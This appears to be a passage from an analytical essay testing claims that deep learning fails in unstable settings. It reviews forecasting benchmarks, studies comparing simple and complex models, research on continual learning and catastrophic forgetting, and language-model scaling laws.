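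According to Nagel, the strategy did well because this kind of momentum happened to be profitable in the historical data. He tested this with artificial data in which rises tended to be followed by falls. The method still followed momentum, and it lost money. A model that had learned from its training data would have bet against momentum instead.

Nagel has the stronger argument for 12-month windows, where the huge model behaves much like a simple rule that favours recent figures. His argument is weaker for longer windows, because similar months may then be years apart. It would also explain why extra features eventually stop helping. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the protocol of Kelly and colleagues with 12 months and 600 features, notes that the benefits of complexity disappear in theory once c exceeds 10 and in practice once it exceeds 50. By then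 the similarities between months have probably come close to their final values.

Neither mechanism gives a large model special protection against change. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a theoretical study of the same class of models, makes the standard assumption in this field that training cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the case to be predicted comes from the same distribution. Such theory can show that a huge model needn't overfit, but it doesn't show what happens when the relationship between predictors and returns changes.

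### Stable and shifting domains

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) expected simple models to beat deep learning in shifting areas of prediction and deep learning to win in stable ones. He sorted 15 areas using five criteria, counting an area as shifting if it met enough of them: its relationships change over time, models don't transfer between institutions, data are scarce for the complexity of the problem, the labels are unreliable, and nobody can write down the causes. By his count, his expectation was correct in 13 of the 15 areas, including eight of the ten shifting ones.

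He carried out three of the tests himself. In one, he trained models to predict the incomes of men in American census data from 1994, then tested them on women. A neural network became slightly more accurate and a logistic regression slightly less accurate. This was one of the two cases that went against his expectation. The other two tests examined change over time. In one of these, he trained six models on 75,088 loans issued by the American company LendingClub in 2011 and 2012, then tested them on later loans. He measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The most complex model, a transformer designed for tables, fell from 0.720 on its training data to 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. A logistic regression with eight variables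 rose by 0.020 over the same period.

The simple model did win here. Its lowest score in any period was 0.674, so it must have scored at least 0.694 on the latest loans. It was also ahead in the middle period, though perhaps by as little as 0.003. But one of its eight variables was the loan's interest rate, which LendingClub sets based on its own assessment of the borrower, and another was the borrower's credit score. The regression could be simple partly because other people's models had already produced much of the risk assessment.

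The other test of change over time concerned deaths among intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression on stays from 2008 to 2014 and tested both on later stays, including some from the period when American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes.

| Period | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–14 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
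| 2015–16 (new codes) | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–19 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network was more accurate than the regression in both later periods, but Lukas named the regression the winner because its score had risen by 0.006 by the last period, while the network's had fallen by 0.194. By that standard, a model that tossed a coin for every patient would also beat the network, because it would score 0.5 in every period. Stability helps a hospital judge how far to trust a score, but it doesn't make up for worse predictions.

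The network's drop from 0.954 also overstates the effect of change, because 0.954 is its score on the patients it was trained on. Part of the drop is overfitting, which would have appeared on new patients from 2008 as well. Separating the two effects would require scores on patients from 2008 to 2014 whom the network hadn't seen. The later figures suggest that overfitting accounts for most of the drop. Between the second and third periods, the regression's score recovered by 0.023 and the network's by 0.020, so the two responded to the changing conditions in almost the same way. The loan test has the same flaw, although there the transformer's later scores really were lower.

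The intensive-care comparison has other weaknesses. The regression used nine variables chosen by experts, while the network used all the available numerical variables, so the models differed in their inputs as well as their complexity. One of the nine was the length of the patient's stay, which is not known until the stay ends.

The wider count also changes if the models are judged by accuracy after the shift. By the figures in Lukas's own table, the simple model was ahead in six of the ten shifting areas, level in one and behind in three. Several of the complex models that lost weren't deep networks. One was mean-variance optimisation, which lost to 1/N. Another was a commercial warning system for sepsis, which Lukas describes as deep learning, but Andrew Wong and colleagues, who tested it in 2021, described as a penalised logistic regression. Among the stable areas, the "simple" models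 include the chess program Stockfish and the physics-based models that weather services run on supercomputers. Lukas calls the survey exploratory, and it can't support firm conclusions.

His most useful idea is that data have a half-life. If conditions change every few years, older records lose their value, and useful data are limited to roughly the half-life multiplied by the number of new cases per year. This would explain why more data can't always make a complex model work. It fits the arithmetic of 1/N very well, but his own example less well. For intensive care, he estimates a half-life of three years and 7,000 new stays a year, which gives 21,000 usable stays, against a requirement of at least 1,200. He replies that a changing setting makes the problem effectively more complex, but doesn't estimate by how much.

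He also sensibly recommends that practitioners train a simple and a complex model on the same data, compare them on shifted data, and adopt the complex one only if it is clearly better there. The intensive-care network would have a fair chance of passing this test.

### Language models that forecast world events

Gigerenzer considers elections and financial crises too unstable for complex algorithms. Large language models now forecast such events in public contests. Unlike the models above, they are not fitted to a table of similar past cases. A typical forecasting bot searches for recent news, passes it to one or more language models, asks for probability estimates and combines them.

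Testing language models on past events is risky because the outcome may be in their training data or turn up in a search. The main contests therefore use questions about events that haven't happened yet. This removes the risk of contamination from training data, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes results from one such contest, ForecastBench. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. It generates others automatically from databases, for example on whether a share price or the number of violent incidents in a country will rise.

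The contest's organisers compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. It also ranked above them on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events and give less advantage to a system that can look up many figures.

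The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates statistically from their answers that year to the 2026 questions. The institute acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more sharply, describing the human baseline as frozen. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

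The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, people were still ahead. Metaculus projected that AI models would overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its selected Pro Forecasters by mid-2027.

In the spring season, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions that counted for the bots. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through a lucky run against the Pros.

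On a question with a yes or no answer, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros),

where the two values of p are the probabilities that each side gave to what actually happened. If the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it doesn't. An average of 0 means that the sides did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
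| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. The Pros led in both 2026 seasons, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. Individual Pros did better than the team score suggests. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, Pros took six of the top ten places in the summer, including the first four, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring. Combining the ten best bots helps, but combining all 274 gave a score of −12.1 against the Pros.

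Nearly all of the improvement in the table came between the middle of 2025 and the beginning of 2026. Newer models explain part of this, and so does more reasoning per answer. In the spring season, Metaculus ran eight language models in two versions each, one of which did more reasoning before it answered. That version scored higher in all eight pairs, though these aren't independent tests because every pair answered the same questions. For GPT-5.1, the average score against the other test bots was 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without. The effect of access to the latest news was less clear. Bots based on the older model DeepSeek-R1 used different search tools or none, and most of the differences between them could have been noise.

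Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that is open to everyone. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang, an independent developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, not counting what others spent training the language models it used.

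The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world and anyone can choose which questions to work on. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He has since changed his mind, and now thinks their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

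### A rule that is still hard to beat

These contests compare AI with people, but Gigerenzer's argument is also about simple rules. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants see the current market price, which serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The simplest strategy is to copy that price, which applies the recency heuristic from the flu example to a market.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with a strategy of repeating the market price they had been given, using results up to 11 August. Of those with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of 527 forecasters would seem to differ from the price by luck alone, but the correction also makes a small real advantage hard to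 detect. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came closest to showing an advantage, so the best people had no more success than the best machine.

Copying the price is a simple rule for whoever uses it, but the price combines the research of many traders, some of whom now use AI, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether simple rules cope better with uncertainty. Price copying also complicates the claim of parity. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that some entrants fetch live prices when they submit their forecasts, in which case part of their score reflects the market's accuracy and not their own. FutureEval is less exposed to this problem, because many of its questions have no corresponding market and the Pros' answers are hidden.

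Some developers report that their bots beat the market. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi. A few months of profit on one portfolio is weak evidence, especially since less successful bettors have no reason to publish their results.

How much forecasts could improve on prediction markets is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports and 6% less for cinema takings. Most of the remaining error may be noise, and when it is, a large difference in knowledge produces only a small difference in score. On the same measure, a sports model that included the quality of both teams did only 0.8 percentage points better than one that included just which team was playing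 at home, and the market did another 0.4 points better. The same effect may partly explain the close finish in the Fragile Families Challenge.

### What the forecasts mean for the instability claim

The results count against the weak instability claim where it compares deep learning with people. On questions about politics, economics and health over the next few months, the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters, who have the intuition and experience that Gigerenzer considers decisive under uncertainty. A statement that there is "no evidence" for deep learning in such situations needs revision. The strong claim, that no refinement can remove the weakness, also looks less likely now that AI systems have nearly closed a large gap with the Pros within a year.

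However, questions about uncertain subjects don't always involve unexpected change. In the spring season, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in no, which often means that nothing changed. The standard instructions Metaculus gives its own bots include a reminder to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. Good human forecasters do the same. A bot can therefore score well partly by following this simple rule, and the published averages don't separate this from the ability to predict change.

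A more direct test would compare bots, people and a status-quo rule on the questions where something did change. It would also count how often each wrongly predicted change. If the bots beat the rule overall but predicted the changes no better than people did, their remaining failures would look like a limit on forecasting in general. If people predicted the changes and the bots didn't, a narrower form of Gigerenzer's claim would still hold.

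AI systems already show signs of one such weakness on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event would be if another happened, for example how crime would respond to a cut in police funding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional questions often concern policies nobody has tried, so neither the training text nor the latest news contains the answer. Forecasts several years ahead raise a similar difficulty, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to score their long-range predictions.

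## Can a network keep learning when its surroundings change?

Forecasting bots can read today's news, but the language models inside them stopped learning when their training ended. A system that continues to learn needs a way to determine how much past data to keep. The recency heuristic keeps only the latest figure, which works well after a sudden jump, but gradual change usually requires keeping more figures.

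### Keeping up with gradual drift

Suppose a level rises by δ at every step, and each observation is the level plus random noise with variance σ². A forecaster predicts the next level by averaging the last w observations. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/w. But the observations are on average (w − 1)/2 steps old, and the forecast is for one step ahead, so the average lags behind by δ(w + 1)/2. The expected squared error is

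σ²/w + (δ(w + 1)/2)².

The table gives the result for σ = 1 and δ = 0.1.

| Observations averaged | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 25.50 | 25.51 |

The error is smallest when w²(w + 1) = 2σ²/δ², which here means using five or six observations rather than only the last one or a long history. If the level drifts ten times more slowly, the best number is about 27. If the drift in one step is as large as the typical noise, the best number is one, which is the recency heuristic.

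A long history becomes useful again if the forecaster also estimates the drift. A straight line fitted to the last w observations has no lag as long as the drift is steady, and its expected squared error is σ²(4w + 2)/(w(w − 1)), which is 0.22σ² for 20 observations and 0.04σ² for 100. If a rising level starts to fall, however, the fitted line will keep sloping upwards for some time.

The size of a neural network's training steps sets the same trade-off. Suppose a network has a single weight θ, which is also its output, and is trained after each observation y to reduce the error ½(y − θ)². One step of gradient descent with step size η changes θ to ηy + (1 − η)θ. This is exponential smoothing, the method that did well on flu during the pandemic, with η in place of α. When η is large, old observations quickly lose their influence on θ. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, many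 of which contribute to several skills, and a step size that suits one skill may ruin another.

### Forgetting old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces its discovery to 1989 research on networks that learned one task after another.

Training a network on a new task can make it forget an earlier one, even when it has the capacity for both. Suppose a network's answer is a·x₁ + b·x₂, with both weights starting at 0. The first task has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 1. Training raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0, because b has no effect on the answer. The second task has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 3. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, until a is 2 and b is 1. The network now gets the second task right, but on the first it answers 2 instead of 1. Weights of 1 and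 2 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the second round of training kept a at 1.

Two of the standard remedies work in this example. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, and training on both tasks together leads to the weights 1 and 2. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, so a stays near 1 and training mostly changes b. Replay needs stored examples, while regularisation needs a good estimate of which weights matter. Both make sense only if the old skills are still worth keeping, which isn't always true when the world has changed.

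### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a long series of equally difficult tasks.

The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet categories at random, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network was trained on 1,200 pictures and tested on 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those in the output layer. It was never tested on earlier tasks, so forgetting them can't explain a decline in performance.

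Well-tuned networks often improved at first and then got steadily worse. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the study, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) reported accuracy of 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network, which has no hidden layers, also reaches about 77%, so by then the deep network's extra layers were no longer much use for learning.

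In networks that had become less able to learn, the researchers found that some ReLU units were dead, meaning they output zero on every example. No gradient passes through a dead unit, so its incoming weights stop changing. In a test with scrambled pictures of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The remaining weights had grown larger, which often slows learning, and many units had become near-copies of each other. Several popular techniques, including the Adam training method, made this decline in learning ability worse.

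This decline can happen even when the surroundings stay the same. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by trial and error. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, a standard learning method did worse after each change. With constant friction, the same method improved for only about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every trial. A robot's behaviour determines what data it collects, so its training data shift as its behaviour changes, even if the floor doesn't.

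Continual backpropagation, the researchers' remedy, is ordinary training plus a regular replacement of units that contribute little. After each example, the program updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. Every so often, the program picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current answers. New units are exempt for a while, as they would otherwise be the next to go. In one experiment, the program replaced roughly one of 512 units in a layer every 200 training steps.

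On the ImageNet tasks, networks trained in this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the researchers tested them. A penalty on large weights, a much older technique, also prevented the decline there. In another test, a network received five new categories at a time until it had 100. With standard training, its final accuracy was 5% below that of a network trained from scratch on all 100, but continual backpropagation removed the difference.

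These networks were small by current standards. Dohare and colleagues explain that they could not study large language models systematically because a single training run costs millions of dollars. We can also learn little about forgetting from their experiments, because they either did not test the networks on old tasks or kept training them on the old categories.

### How current systems adapt

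Most large systems avoid both problems by not training while in use. They still have ways to adapt, which *Continual Learning Exam* describes with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates the system. If the weights are frozen, only s can change.

Periodic retraining changes the weights in large batches. According to Dohare and colleagues, developers who have substantial new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on both old and new data. This avoids forgetting and gives the new network a full set of working units, but it is expensive and requires enough examples of the new conditions. The system also becomes out of date between training runs. The coding tool Cursor updates some of its models more often, using data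 from many users. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, objects that this gives individual users no way to teach the model something specific to their own work.

In-context learning lets a language model use examples or facts in its prompt without changing its weights. In the river example, a parent's message that a crocodile has arrived could change the model's advice. But someone has to supply that message, and it has to fit into the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes, from tests with long texts, that models can also overlook information in this window. The information is lost when the conversation ends unless the system has saved it elsewhere.

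Retrieval and written memory solve this last problem by storing text outside the model and adding relevant parts to later prompts. The store can hold documents, records of past attempts or instructions that the model wrote for itself after a mistake. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights that wrote such notes from feedback during use. The notes remained useful when the researchers gave them to a different model, so a company could replace the model without losing what the agents had learned. This approach needs feedback that shows whether an attempt succeeded. It fails if the system saves a wrong lesson, can't find the right note, or needs a skill that is hard to put into words.

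Test-time training updates some of a network's weights while it is in use. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so they can train further on any prompt without anyone labeling it. The method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compresses a text into the weights as the model reads it. With 128,000 tokens of text, it was 2.7 times faster than a standard transformer, which has to look back over all the earlier tokens for each new one.

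Updating all the weights usually takes too much computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one such update on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) therefore changes only one matrix in certain blocks of the network. The training signal is also limited, because predicting a text teaches a model what the text contains but not whether it is true. Some methods reward a model based on its own sampled answers, which may reinforce any mistake it makes consistently.

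Many of these updates are also temporary. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts adaptation during use as continual learning only if the information accumulates and affects later predictions. A method that resets its weights after each document doesn't meet this standard, even if it handles each document well.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

Sutton thinks that these additions miss the main point. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. Learning from experience means acting, seeing the result and adjusting. He argued that in a normal conversation, a model receives no signal about what the right answer would have been, and that an unexpected reply doesn't change the model.

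Patel answered that such flexibility does exist within the context window. A model working on a maths problem may drop a failing approach and try another. He also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who begin with human knowledge have tended to get locked into it, which is the theme of "The Bitter Lesson". He admitted he was speculating about why this happens.

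*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* also argues in reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. On this view, a frozen model with a growing set of notes does learn. Sutton rejected this idea in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying of assistants that remember their users, "Their weights never change."

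The two sides disagree partly about what the word "learning" means. In the formula above, one side counts a change in s as learning, while the other requires a change in θ. But they also disagree about a practical question, which is how much a system can learn from text alone. Javed accepts that some learning can happen through context. As an example of learning that can't, he describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Written notes would hardly be enough for that, though they may well be enough for an office assistant that needs to know how a client likes reports to look.

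Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any system in it. Every model is therefore a rough approximation, and a system has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it is in. This argument applies to simple rules and people as much as to networks. It is also a reason to expect that systems will always need to learn during use, however large their training sets become.

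Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure has the network learn a separate step size for each weight, and adds fresh random units, as continual backpropagation does. In the example with two weights, a tiny step size for weight a would have preserved what the network had learned from the first task. Javed doesn't think developers can apply this to existing language models, because the network has to learn the step sizes from the start. They would need to train a new model. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the idea, so they have a commercial interest in it, and they were speaking to a venture capital firm.

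### What the tests found

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of adapting the language model Qwen3-8B to several kinds of change. Two only rewrote the model's instructions, four retrained its weights, and two compressed new information into small additions or temporary changes.

In one experiment, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA, a method that leaves the weights frozen and improves the prompt by trial and error, raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. A system can therefore forget even when its weights are frozen, because learning a new task can overwrite useful instructions in its prompt. Only SDFT, which retrains the weights while pulling the model's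 answers towards those of its previous version, finished at or above the original model's level on all three tasks.

Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Methods like SDFT had trouble with these facts because they keep the model close to its previous version, which also preserves outdated answers. The researchers call this "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, adapted best to new facts, but it required the current correct answers and was sensitive to errors in the reward.

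No method was best for every kind of change, as expected from the drift calculation, because a system that retains what it learned earlier is slower to correct it. The experiments used only one model, with eight billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading systems, and the first experiment tested only one task order. The ranking of the methods may not hold for other models or task orders.

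*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested much stronger models on 120 series of office and professional assignments. Each series has five levels, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. Later levels build on files, preferences and lessons from earlier ones. All the systems had frozen weights but could keep notes. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. Across all 17 combinations of model and software, the feedback and second attempt together added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

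The paper presents these results as evidence that sustained learning is difficult for current models, but the rules of the exam account for much of the low score. A system that learns nothing and has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches would pass an average of 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵ = 2.29 of the five levels, or 46%, and would complete the whole series 24% of the time. Those figures are very close to Claude Code's, but they don't prove that Claude Code learned nothing. If later levels are harder, a steady pass rate would itself be a sign of learning. A clearer test would run the same system with its notes erased after every level and compare the scores.

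In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) propose changing the design of the network itself. They compare current language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness but can't form new long-term memories. A transformer has no parts that change at an intermediate rate. The part that handles the current text changes with every token, while the feed-forward blocks, which store much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training.

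Their experimental model, Hope, replaces each feed-forward block with several that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones hold knowledge for longer. In the drift example, this is like averaging over one, five and 20 observations at once and learning how to combine the results. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it and can pass it back. Behrouz and colleagues tested the design on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and they describe the results as promising. The design could plausibly reduce forgetting, but it can't guarantee that knowledge is kept, because the slower blocks also change and have limited capacity.

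### Deep learning or frozen weights?

Part of the failure comes from developers choosing to train a network once and then freeze it, whereas the strong instability claim rules out any cure. In the drift example, a forecast frozen at the current level has a squared error of 1 after ten steps and 100 after 100 steps. If the forecast is instead the average of the last five observations, its squared error stays at 0.29 for as long as the drift continues.

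Lukas argues that continual learning "merely delays collapse" in changing fields such as medicine and finance, because the model is always chasing a moving target. The calculation shows that a learner can lag behind a moving target without falling further behind. His better point is that correct answers often arrive late, sometimes only after the model has done damage. If each observation in the example reached the forecaster 20 steps late, the squared error of the five-observation average would rise from 0.29 to 5.49. A lender may wait years to find out which borrowers default. This delay is just as much a problem for a simple regression or an experienced loan officer. Lukas also mentions problems specific to frequent updates. Doctors lose trust in a model whose predictions flip between versions, regulators struggle to approve software that keeps changing, and fraudsters can exploit the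 period while a new version is in preparation.

Unfreezing the weights isn't enough, as the walking robot showed. Standard training methods can make a network lose its plasticity, or ability to learn, even when its surroundings stay the same. This is a weakness of deep learning as usually practised, and a modest change to the training method removed it in small networks. Nobody has yet shown that the same remedy works in a language model that learns from its users for years. The little evidence on network size is mildly encouraging. When Dohare and colleagues repeated the scrambled-digits test on networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer, the smallest lost the most plasticity over 150 tasks, although even the largest lost some.

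## Does more computing power make a system smarter or only faster?

Larger networks take more computing power to train, and their advantage in the scrambled-digits test is a benefit other than speed. Under the strong reading of Gigerenzer's claim, extra computing power brings no such benefits. Whether it does depends on how developers use it. They can run the same program faster, train a larger model on more data, or let a model take more steps before it answers.

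Running the same program on a faster computer gives the same answer sooner, so in this case more computing power makes the system only faster, by definition, unless someone needs the answer by a particular time. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes two days to calculate, but useful if a faster computer finishes it in an hour.

Deep Blue played against a clock, so its speed let it search further ahead. If a chess program considers six replies to every move, after discarding the pointless ones, searching d moves ahead means examining about 6^d positions. A computer six times as fast can search one move further in the same time, and one 36 times as fast can search two moves further. Speed does improve the program's moves, but each extra move of search takes six times as much computation as the last. Deep Blue's strength also came from chess experts, who, Gigerenzer notes,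 had tuned the rules it used to evaluate positions.

The psychologist Tom Griffiths draws a different lesson from the match, namely that Kasparov must have chosen what to think about far more efficiently than Deep Blue did. In *Humans*, a talk published by Edge, Griffiths (2019) estimated that Kasparov could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, using about as much energy as a light bulb. He put Deep Blue at 100,000 moves a second, which is far too low, as the usual figure is up to 200 million positions. Yet Kasparov won one of the six games in 1997 and drew three.

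### What computing power buys in board games

In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play it on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. They learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself while a search through possible moves improves on the network's first choice.

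Jones rated the players on the Elo scale, as chess tournaments do. If one player's rating is Δ points above another's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

Between random play and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 points. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which gives a 70% chance of winning. Jones puts the chance at roughly two thirds and compares it to a simple lottery. If each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice the compute wins exactly two thirds of the time. Training may therefore amount to collecting a larger pool of strategies, though Jones considers the resemblance a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength also grows as a power of compute in Connect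 Four and Pentago.

More computing power for search during a game could make up for less in training. For each tenfold increase in training, a player needed only about one fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Jones had expected search to need much less computing power than training, because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

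The gains end at perfect play. The training compute needed to reach it rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If this continued, a 19 × 19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as a 9 × 9 board.

Stronger play is an ability, not just speed. But Hex doesn't quite refute the strong compute claim. Refuting it would require a problem that a smaller system fails at however long it runs. Hex has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, so even a very crude program could play perfectly if it had time to try every line. The game also suits computing power unusually well because self-play turns compute into new training data, which can't be done for next year's flu season.

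### Scaling laws for language models

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes how the loss falls as compute, data or model size grows.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of data held it back, they found that

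L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found an approximate power law for ordinary language models.

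The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that a large enough model would predict every text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. E is the loss that remains even for an ideal model, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. In this formula, compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor, but reduces it faster. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 for this part.

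The table compares the two formulas for a model that starts with a loss of 3, assuming a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.155.

| Training compute | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 2.15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 1.85 |

Up to a thousandfold increase in compute, the formulas are hard to tell apart. Beyond that they diverge, and in the formula with a floor, no amount of compute can halve the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, not universal theorems. The floor applies to people too, since nobody can know which of several reasonable words a writer chose.

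Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected Kaplan and colleagues on how to divide compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so the same compute can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that with ten times the compute, the model would grow 5.5 times and the data 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attribute the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short training look less effective than it was.

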